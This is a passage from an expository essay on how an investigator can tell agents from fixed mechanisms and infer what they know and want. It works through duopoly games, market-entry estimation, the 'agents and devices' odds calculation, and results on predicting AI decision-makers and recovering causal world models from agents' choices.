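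In the simultaneous game, firm 2 does not see q₁, and firm 1 has to take q₂ as given. If firm 1 has no costs, its best output is (100 − q₂)/2. Each firm's output is the best response to the other's only at q₁ = 40 and q₂ = 20, so both games have the same outputs and the same price of 40. Firm 1 produces a lot in the simultaneous game because it has no costs, whereas in the sequential game it does so because firm 2 will respond by producing less.

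An investigator who knew firm 1's costs could tell the games apart. Without this knowledge, a whole range of explanations fits the data. Suppose firm 2 finds out q₁ with probability r and otherwise has to guess. If firm 1's unit cost is 20r, the equilibrium outputs are again 40 and 20. For example, a cost of 10 with a 50% chance of a leak fits the data as well as a cost of 0 with no leak or a cost of 20 with a certain leak.

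The table shows what three experiments would reveal. Each cell gives firm 1's output and then firm 2's.

| Experiment | Firm 2 sees q₁ (costs 20 and 20) | Firm 2 does not (costs 0 and 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40, 20 | 40, 20 |
| Demand rises, so that the price is 130 minus total output | 55, 27.5 | 50, 30 |
| Experimenter sets q₁ to 30 without warning | 30, 25 | 30, 20 |
| Experimenter sets q₁ to 30 and announces it beforehand | 30, 25 | 30, 25 |

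The rise in demand distinguishes the two games if each firm's unit cost is constant, because a leader expands more than its follower, while simultaneous movers expand by the same amount. It may not distinguish them under other cost patterns. When a leader produces more, its follower produces less, which limits the fall in price and is worth q₁/2 to the leader per extra unit. A simultaneous mover doesn't get this benefit, but it has exactly the same incentives if its marginal cost is 20 − q₁/2, which falls as it produces more. It would choose 40 before the rise in demand and 55 after it, and firm 2 would choose 20 and 27.5.

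That marginal cost becomes negative above 40 units, which is absurd, but adding 30 to every marginal cost and to the price at zero output fixes this without changing any outputs. To distinguish the firm with falling costs from a real leader by changing demand, the experimenter has to change how steeply the price falls. If each extra unit lowered the price by 2 instead of 1, the original leader and follower would produce 20 and 10, but the firm with falling costs and its rival would produce 16 and 12.

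Changing q₁ without warning avoids the problem, since the result depends on firm 2 alone. If firm 2 sees the lower output, it moves to (80 − 30)/2 = 25. Otherwise it stays at 20. If the output leaks with probability r, firm 2's average response is 20 + 5r, so repeating the experiment gives an estimate of r.

The announcement can't distinguish the two versions of firm 2, because it gives both the same information and both respond in the same way. Repetition can have the same effect. If firm 2 learns the price at the end of each month, it can work out what firm 1 produced, so only firm 2's response within the month is informative.

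### Links between decision rules

The two games also differ in how the firms' decision rules depend on each other. The follower's rule specifies an output for every q₁ it might observe. The best output is (80 − q₁)/2 however the leader chose q₁, so the follower has no reason to change its rule when the leader's rule changes. The leader's decision is therefore not s-reachable from the follower's, because once the follower observes q₁, knowing the leader's rule would not help it choose.

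The leader's rule does depend on the follower's. If firm 2 made 20 units regardless of the leader's output, the leader would do best to make 30 units instead of 40. The link therefore runs only from the follower's rule to the leader's, opposite to the information edge.

In the simultaneous game, each rule is a single number. Each firm's best number depends on the other's, so there are links in both directions and no information edge.

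This contrast relies on the follower responding well to every output, including those the leader never chooses. Without that requirement, the sequential game has other Nash equilibria. For instance, the follower might produce 26⅔ whatever it sees, and the leader's best response is then also 26⅔. If the leader switched to another rule, the follower would have to change its own rule to keep responding well. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions exclude such equilibria.

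Observing a link between rules takes two interventions. After the experimenter announces that firm 1 will always make 30, both versions of firm 2 make 25. The follower is applying its old rule to firm 1's new output, while the simultaneous mover has adopted a new rule. To tell them apart, the experimenter makes firm 1 produce 50 in a single month without announcing it. The follower drops to 15, while the simultaneous mover stays at 25.

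### Changes that only some agents know about

Forcing a firm to produce a particular amount is rarely possible. Subsidising it is easier, and the experimenter can choose whom to tell. Hammond and colleagues only considered interventions that all agents know about or that none do. Mishra and colleagues allow each agent to know about a different set of changes, and calculate the result in stages:

1. Make the changes that everyone knows about and find an equilibrium.
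2. Fix the rules of the agents who will hear of nothing else.
3. Make the next change, let the remaining agents choose again, and fix the rules of those who will hear nothing further.
4. Continue until every change is in place, and then work out what happens.

Suppose firm 1 gets a subsidy of 10 per unit and firm 2 is not told. In the simultaneous game, firm 2 still produces 20, and firm 1's best response is (110 − 20)/2 = 45. In the sequential game, firm 1 expands to 50, and firm 2, following the same rule as before, cuts its output to 15.

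| Who knows about the subsidy | Firm 2 sees q₁ | Firm 2 does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 only | 50, 15 | 45, 20 |
| Both firms | 50, 15 | 46⅔, 16⅔ |

Telling the follower about the subsidy makes no difference, because it only needs to know q₁. A simultaneous mover has to guess q₁, so knowing about the subsidy helps it. The experimenter can therefore subsidise firm 1 once secretly and once publicly, and check whether firm 2 behaves differently. She does not need to know either firm's costs.

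Partly visible changes can also mislead. Mishra and colleagues give an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator serves five years and the defector goes free. Normally both defect and serve four years in total.

Alice then hears that both will go free if both cooperate, but Bob hears nothing. Cooperating is now a best response for her if she expects Bob to cooperate. If she chooses at random while Bob defects as before, their total sentence is five years when she cooperates and four when she defects, so the offer raises the expected total from four years to 4.5. An investigator who wrongly thought that Bob had also heard the offer might conclude that he did not mind prison.

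The method has had little testing on data. Mishra and colleagues use small teaching examples, say that the calculation is intractable in general, and leave tests on larger examples to future work.

### Commitment

A firm can gain from moving first only if its rival learns what it did. Mishra and colleagues show this with a game in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

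| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower chooses left and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to bottom and the follower knows, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom privately, the follower still chooses left. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but it is 1 in their payoff table, which is less than the leader gets without committing.

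Committing to a random choice can be better still. If the leader chooses by tossing a coin, and the follower knows this but not the result, left gives the follower 0.5 on average and right gives 1. The follower therefore chooses right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader's best commitment is to choose top two-thirds of the time, which gives an average of 3⅔ if the follower, who is now indifferent, still chooses right.

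The coin toss is also a good test of whether the follower sees the leader's move or only knows the leader's rule. If the leader always chose top or always chose bottom, a follower who knew the rule would also know the move, so the test could not distinguish the two.

| What the follower knows | After top | After bottom | Leader's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the rule nor the move | left | left | 1.5 |
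| The rule | right | right | 3.5 |
| The move | left | right | 2.5 |

A follower who knows the leader's move has an information edge from the leader's decision to its own. A follower who knows only the leader's decision rule has no such edge, but its own decision rule responds to the leader's.

### Firms' information in market data

Economists who study real markets can seldom run such experiments. They usually assume what firms know about one another and then estimate the payoffs that best explain the data. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated payoffs can be wrong too.

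*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) illustrates the problem with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns an amount drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. It earns 0.5 less if its rival also enters, and nothing if it stays out. Each firm knows what it would earn alone but may not know what its rival would earn alone.

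| What firms know about the rival's earnings | Markets that both firms enter |
| --- | --- |
| Both know everything | 6.25% |
| One knows everything, the other nothing (in one equilibrium) | 10.9% |
| Neither knows anything | 16% |

If both firms know everything, they both enter only when each would earn more than 0.5 alone, which happens in one sixteenth of markets. If neither knows anything about the other, each enters when it would earn more than 0.2 alone, so both enter in 16% of markets and some lose money. An investigator who sees that 16% and wrongly assumes that the firms know everything will conclude that a rival reduces a firm's earnings by only 0.2, when the true figure is 0.5. Assuming the wrong move order can cause a similar error, in which the investigator mistakes a firm that moves first for one with low costs.

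One approach is to find every payoff that fits the data under some assumption about information. There are infinitely many such assumptions, but the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris found a way to avoid checking each one. Suppose a mediator knows everything and privately advises each firm whether to enter, and each firm does best to follow the advice, given what it knows about its own earnings and how the mediator works. The outcomes such mediators can bring about are exactly the equilibrium outcomes that are possible when firms know their own earnings and perhaps something more, because the advice can represent whatever else a firm might know.

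Magnolfi and Roncoroni use this result to test a candidate set of payoffs by solving a single optimisation problem. The result also shows that outcomes alone reveal little about information, because many different arrangements of information can lead to the same outcomes.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni apply the method to supermarkets in 484 local markets in northern and central Italy. They ask whether large shopping malls, which contain their own grocery stores, drive out local supermarkets. Under the assumption that the supermarket groups know everything about one another, malls reduce profits for two of the three types of group. Under the weaker assumption, the data are consistent with either a positive or a negative effect, and with much stronger competition between the supermarket groups.

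The difference matters for policy. In eight small markets that had a mall but no supermarket, the model with full information predicts that two or more groups would be more likely to enter if the mall were removed. Under the weaker assumption, that probability could rise or fall. If the groups' information stays the same when the mall disappears, the range for the expected number of entrants even shifts down in most of these markets.

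Magnolfi and Roncoroni do not try to infer what the groups know. They suspect that data on whether firms enter are too crude for this, and that data on richer choices, such as how much to produce, might reveal more. However, an assumption about information can be rejected if no payoffs make it fit the data. When they assumed that groups know only their own earnings, rivals seemed to do almost no harm or even to help, which they took as a sign of a poor fit. That estimate also assumed that the groups' unobserved earnings were unrelated, so that assumption may be the cause of the poor fit.

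*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) reports that some popular assumptions about information may be too strong, since no payoffs may be compatible with them. It also assumes that firms can see one another's actions in equilibrium. Under this assumption, the set of possible payoffs has at most 5% of the volume that the mediator method allows. This is a large gain in precision, but it comes from assuming the edges that an investigator might want to discover.

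*Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* takes an intermediate approach, using data on grocery stores opening and closing. As Magnolfi and Roncoroni describe it, part of each firm's earnings is public and part is private, and the paper estimates the size of each part from the data. This estimates what firms know, but only within a family of possibilities that the modeller has chosen.

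### Who leads in soft drinks and beer

Other economists have tested move order directly. *Econometric Analysis of Collusive Behavior in a Soft-Drink Market* (Gasmi, Laffont and Vuong, 1992) uses data on Coca-Cola and Pepsi from 1968 to 1986 to estimate demand and costs under several models of how the companies set prices and advertising. In some models the companies chose simultaneously, in others one led, and in others they colluded on prices, advertising or both.

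Gasmi and colleagues could not reject collusion, and they used statistical tests to choose the form of collusion that best fitted the data. This does not show that the companies colluded, but it suggests that asking which company moved first may have been a mistake, because two firms that maximise their joint profit do not need a leader.

The duopoly shows why such tests depend so heavily on costs. If its costs and the price at zero output both rise by 30, the price is 130 minus total output. Outputs of 40 and 20 are then consistent with a leader and a follower who both have unit costs of 50, simultaneous movers with unit costs of 30 and 50, or colluding firms with unit costs of 10 each. Gasmi and colleagues had to estimate costs from the same data, using assumptions about how demand and costs behave.

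These tests also assume that the companies are playing some equilibrium. In an earlier thesis on the same industry, Gasmi (1988) says his essential hypothesis is that each period's data are equilibrium outcomes of a specified game. Under this assumption, the tests can compare the games on the investigator's list, but the game they select may still be wrong if the true game is not on it.

Rojas (2008), in *Price Competition in U.S. Brewing*, adds more candidate models. In one, other brewers collude by matching Budweiser's price changes. In others, either Budweiser alone or all of Anheuser-Busch's brands lead, and competitors respond in their own interest. Rojas suggests that a natural experiment, an outside change that affects the market, can replace complicated statistical comparisons between such models. The rise in demand in the duopoly would be one example, and it has the same weakness,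 because its interpretation depends on assumptions about costs.

A more direct natural experiment would be an accident, such as a breakdown at a bottling plant, that changed one firm's output without anyone telling its rival. But if the news got out before the rival made its choice, it would work like an announcement, and even a rival that normally never sees the other firm's output would respond.

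## Inference with few or no interventions

An investigator who can neither intervene on the environment nor find a natural experiment must rely on assumptions instead. A mechanism that follows a fixed rule could behave identically to any given agent, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two. She can still judge which explanation is more plausible, because few fixed rules would happen to produce behavior that looks purposeful.

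### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two families of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system that pursues some goal, perhaps with mistakes. Each family predicts the behaviour by averaging over its members, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Let M_g and M_d be the probabilities that the agent family and the device family give to the observed behaviour. If the two families start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

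Pr(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The family of all possible devices includes an exact match for any given agent, but that device may be one of trillions and so have very little weight in the family's average.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle wants one of the balloons and takes a best move at each step with probability 1 − ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε. The device hypothesis is that the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves and then calculated the odds of agent versus device.

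| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | agent | about 700 trillion to 1 |
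| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

Even odds this large depend on which explanations are on the list. The agents in the fifth row can occasionally change their goal. When Orseau and colleagues assumed each agent had a single goal for the whole path, the same moves favoured a device by about a trillion to 1. Someone who had not considered that goals could change would have been very confident in the wrong explanation. The triangle that turns at walls might also look more like an agent if the list of goals included avoiding walls.

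### Few options and lucky accidents

A long path through a maze gives an agent many chances to show what it wants. The mouse on the ice has only two options and always faces the same situation. Suppose it may want cheese or want to avoid it. If it goes right r times in n runs, the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use on the grid give that sequence of choices a probability of

r!(n − r)! / (n + 1)!

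under the agent family, and exactly the same probability under the device family. After ten runs to the right, for example, both probabilities are 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half for ever, whatever it does.

The data become informative once they cover several regimes. Suppose the mouse makes ten runs in each of the four combinations of p and q from the first table of the mouse's choices, and always picks the better direction. The agent family gives 40 good choices in a row a probability of 1/41. A device that reacts to the regime must have the correct habit in each one, so the probability under the device family is 1/11⁴, or 1/14,641. The odds are now about 357 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the mouse had gone to the right in all 40 runs, they would be about 390 million to 1 in favour of a device. Bayes' rule combines the evidence, but most of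 that evidence still comes from changes in the environment.

Kenton and colleagues' rock, which happens to fit a pipe perfectly, is an even harder case because it has only one option. A prior can help. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits when written as a computer program. "Lies still" is a very short program, whereas a description of the rock as an agent has to include the pipe and a goal of blocking it. One could also assume that rocks rarely have goals. Both assumptions are sensible, but the conclusion then comes from the prior, and no behavior of the rock could correct it.

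For more complicated systems, the choice of prior limits the odds in favour of an agent, however long one watches. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. If a planner took 20 bits, the odds could not exceed about a million to 1. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises devices for the time they take to compute. But the comparison does not penalise agents for planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The choice of penalties decides the answer in borderline cases such as the thermostat, where "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

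Even with a well-chosen prior, a high posterior probability that a system is an agent means that a goal summarises its behaviour compactly. It does not guarantee that the behaviour would change if its consequences did, which is what Kenton and colleagues ask. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Described as a device, the network is an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, so there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. Yet the frozen network would go on playing in the same way if the rules of Go changed.

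### Looking at the mechanism

Another response is to stop relying on behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues that if people infer agency only from what a system does, they will count a good imitation of an agent as an agent. It proposes a condition based on how the system processes information, and sorts systems into three classes. The simplest systems respond only to their current input. Systems in the second class have a memory, but always combine past and present inputs in the same way. In the third class, the system's own activity changes the rule by which it responds. According to the paper, only systems in the third class can be agents, but being in that class is not sufficient.

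Membership is not enough to show that a system has a goal. A river deepens its bed as it flows, which changes how it responds to the next storm, but we don't generally think it is trying to reach the sea.

It is harder to judge whether the condition is necessary, because it is often unclear which class a system belongs to. The toy mouse that learns from its first 20 runs could belong to the second class or the third, depending on whether its "rule" means its fixed program or the habit it learns. The paper puts on/off thermostats in the first class but bang-bang thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second.

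The approach is still useful in practice when the investigator can read a program's code, because access to the system can replace experiments on the environment. For example, if she finds that the program stores nothing between runs, she knows that it cannot learn from one run to the next.

### Predicting a known decision-maker

Suppose an investigator knows which variable is the decision and can record the utility. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well she could predict the agent's choices in an environment where she has never seen it act. They assume that the agent chooses the best option according to its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of each option in the original environment. They call the second assumption grounding.

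Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, so that as many patients as possible get well. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| 2 | 0 | ill | well |
| 3 | 0 | well | ill |
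| 4 | 1 | well | well |
| 5 | 0 | ill | ill |

Treatment 1 makes 60% of patients well and treatment 0 only 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose it then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. The data do not show what the second drug does to types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen them with that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both fit all the original data but make different predictions about these patients.

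| The AI's model | Well with treatment 0 and the drug | Well with treatment 1 and the drug | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | treatment 1 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | treatment 0 |

The preference gap is the difference in expected utility between two options in the agent's own model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, it is 0.6 in model 1 and −0.4 in model 2. To find how low the gap could go, start with the patients whose results are certain. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 makes all of them well, and treatment 0 makes half of them well, which is 20% of all patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, the other 60% all get well with treatment 0 and none do with treatment 1:

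0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the opposite case, treatment 1 makes everyone well and the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues express this as a lower bound of −0.8 on the gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Since either treatment could be better, the investigator cannot rule out either choice.

They prove exactly when she can. If the agent knows nothing further about the individual patient, she can rule out option a if and only if, for some other option b,

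Pr(well, Z = z | b) > Pr(well, Z = z | a) + Pr(Z ≠ z | a)

where z is the value that the intervention will give to Z. The left-hand side is the worst possible result for b, and the right-hand side is the best possible result for a. For example, suppose that among patients who already have the right blood pressure, b makes 80% well and a makes 50% well. She can rule out a only if more than about 77% of patients already have that blood pressure.

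The condition can never rule out the agent's old choice, because data from one environment always fit a model in which the second drug affects nobody's recovery and the old treatment remains the best. The investigator may therefore be able to infer from the bounds that an agent will keep doing what it did, but can never infer that it will switch, which is the behavior that would distinguish it from a fixed process.

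More environments can remove this limit. Suppose the change will affect both blood pressure and cholesterol. At one hospital, half the patients already have the right blood pressure, and 90% of those also have the right cholesterol, so only 45% match on both. If the AI also works at a second hospital where everyone takes the blood-pressure drug, perhaps 90% of patients there match on both. With the same success rates of 80% for option b and 50% for option a, b now makes at least 72% of patients well and a at most 55%. The investigator can therefore predict that the AI will choose b, even if it has always chosen a at the first hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that several environments give tighter bounds than one.

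An assumption about the causal structure can have a similar effect. If nothing influences both blood pressure and recovery, the drug should make everyone respond like the patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Everyone would then recover with treatment 1 and half would recover with treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also narrows the range.

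What the investigator can infer depends heavily on how much she knows about what has changed. If she and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, and she can rule out nothing from past behaviour. Partial knowledge helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, instead of 40%. For patients with that blood pressure, the lower bounds are −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse, so both treatments remain possible.

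The other assumptions can also be relaxed slightly. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), the original bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 loosen to about −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have its own idea of health. If it considers at least 90% of the patients recorded as healthy to be healthy, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between what the AI wants and what the investigator records, both bounds are −1, so an investigator who has to infer both the AI's utility and its beliefs learns nothing from this method.

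### Learning about the environment from an agent

At the other extreme, an investigator may have seen how the agent responds to every change she can think of. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the agent's choices would then reveal almost everything about how the environment works. They consider a single decision that does not affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. They assume the investigator knows the utility function and the list of variables, but not the arrows between them or their probabilities.

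Suppose a caretaker goes down to a cellar every morning and decides whether to wear boots. Wearing boots lowers the caretaker's utility by 0.2, and getting wet feet lowers it by 1. The caretaker knows how the cellar works but cannot see in advance whether it has flooded. The investigator wants to know how often the cellar floods when a certain valve is open.

1. She announces that with probability q she will open the valve and let things take their course, and that otherwise she will drain the cellar.
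2. If an open valve causes a flood 60% of the time, the overall chance of a flood is 0.6q. Boots are worth wearing when this exceeds 0.2, so the caretaker starts to wear them at q = 1/3.
3. The investigator sees the switch at 1/3 and calculates 0.2 ÷ 1/3 = 0.6.

In general, let a be the advantage of wearing boots under the intervention she is interested in, and b the advantage of going without them under the alternative. Her choice switches at q = b / (a + b). Here a is 0.4 and b is 0.2.

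With the valve closed, she uses flooding the cellar as the alternative, because the caretaker might never wear boots and draining it would then not produce a switch. If the caretaker stops wearing boots when q reaches 0.84, the chance of a flood with the valve closed is 5%. She then repeats this without touching the valve and finds a switch at about 0.95, which means that the cellar floods on 16% of ordinary days. The valve must be open on 20% of them, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. She has now inferred the whole model from whether the caretaker wears boots.

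The theorem covers mixtures of all local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables (for instance, by fixing or flipping its value). For almost all tasks of this kind, the choices of an agent that is optimal under every such mixture are enough to identify the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so an agent that maximises expected utility would ignore it.

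Richens and Everitt also allow for agents whose expected utility falls short of the best possible by up to δ, and they call this shortfall regret. If the caretaker's regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch could come between q = 0.25 and q = 0.42, and the investigator would put the chance of a flood somewhere between 48% and 80%. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the reconstructed graph.

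They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden binary variables. They report that it can recover the causal model from the agents' choices, and they compare its errors at different levels of regret with those of random guessing. The simulated agents were designed to stay within the regret bound, so the results test the reconstruction method but not whether real agents adapt well enough for it to be used on them.

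The method also assumes that the caretaker adapts. If the caretaker is a machine that always wears boots, it never switches, and the investigator learns nothing about the valve. The investigator could detect some false switches. For example, if a machine put on boots at q = 0.1 in the first experiment, the calculated chance of a flood would be 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the investigator would know that an assumption was wrong.

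### Changing the goal instead of the environment

The caretaker's choice of boots does not affect the cellar, but most agents change the world they act in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such agents, provided that they accept instructions. The investigator then varies the agent's goal instead of intervening on the environment.

Suppose a robot takes the mouse's place on the ice and returns to the middle square after each run. The investigator wants to find out how often the robot ends up on the right when it tries to go right. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can move left first and then succeed in at most k of its next 20 attempts to go right, or it can move right first and then succeed in more than k. The robot's first move shows which outcome it thinks is more likely. If each attempt succeeds with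 probability 0.75, the chance of at most 14 successes is 38%, and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. A good robot therefore moves right first when k = 14 and left first when k = 15. From this switch, the investigator concludes that the robot expects about 15 successes in 20 attempts.

Longer tasks give more precise answers. Let P be the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of up to n subgoals and always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

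√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.75 and n = 101, this is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. But an agent that is good only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it is perfect at those goals.

Their proof assumes that the agent never randomises and sees the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, δ must be less than one half, because a robot could toss a coin to choose between the two ways of achieving its goal. One of the two always comes true, so the robot would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the ice. The error bound is also somewhat larger. With P = 0.75 and 101 subgoals, it is about 0.10 for a perfect agent.

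Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model. Their own method derives the model from the policy and the goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so an investigator who has only the policy cannot expect to recover both the goal and the model.

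A robot's responses to new goals show what it has learned about its actions, but not whether it adapts when those actions stop working, so they don't fully determine the labels in an influence diagram. A robot with a frozen policy could contain an accurate model of the original ice and still give the old answers after the ice changed.

### Regime changes that nobody planned

Sometimes a government, a competitor or the weather makes a change that the investigator could not. Robert Lucas set out the underlying idea in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. People choose their decision rules in light of government policy, so a new policy changes those rules, and a statistical relationship that held under the old policy may break down. Lucas meant this as a warning to forecasters, but someone looking for decisions can use the breakdown as evidence of them.

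The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the United States in the 1960s, inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was low, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down by tolerating inflation. But if workers and firms come to expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. In the 1970s, the country had both high inflation and high unemployment.

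We would expect this if people had adapted, but it is weak evidence that they did. The price of oil also rose sharply in 1973, which could have raised both inflation and unemployment even if every worker and firm had kept its old rule. A natural change can replace an experiment only if it meets the same conditions as a planned one. The old rule must stop being the best, and the people affected must know about the change and have time to respond. The investigator must also know what changed.

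She also needs to separate the effect of the change from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. Suppose the cheese moves to the left on the day somebody installs a lamp there, and the mouse's share of runs to the left rises from 0% to 90%. A clockwork toy with a light sensor might do the same in response to the lamp alone. If a similar mouse in another cage gets the lamp but its cheese stays where it was, and its share rises from 0% to 30%, the cheese probably accounts for about 60 percentage points of the first mouse's rise. This assumes that both mice would react to the lamp in the same way, and that the effects of the lamp and the cheese add up.

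The reason for the change also matters. If someone moved the cheese because the mouse had already started going left, the mouse was not responding to the cheese. A change that forces the behaviour doesn't help either, because a wall across the right-hand side would also turn the clockwork mouse back.

Even a clean natural change usually adds only one regime. To rule out the scent follower as well as the clockwork mouse, the investigator would have to wait for the ice to change too.
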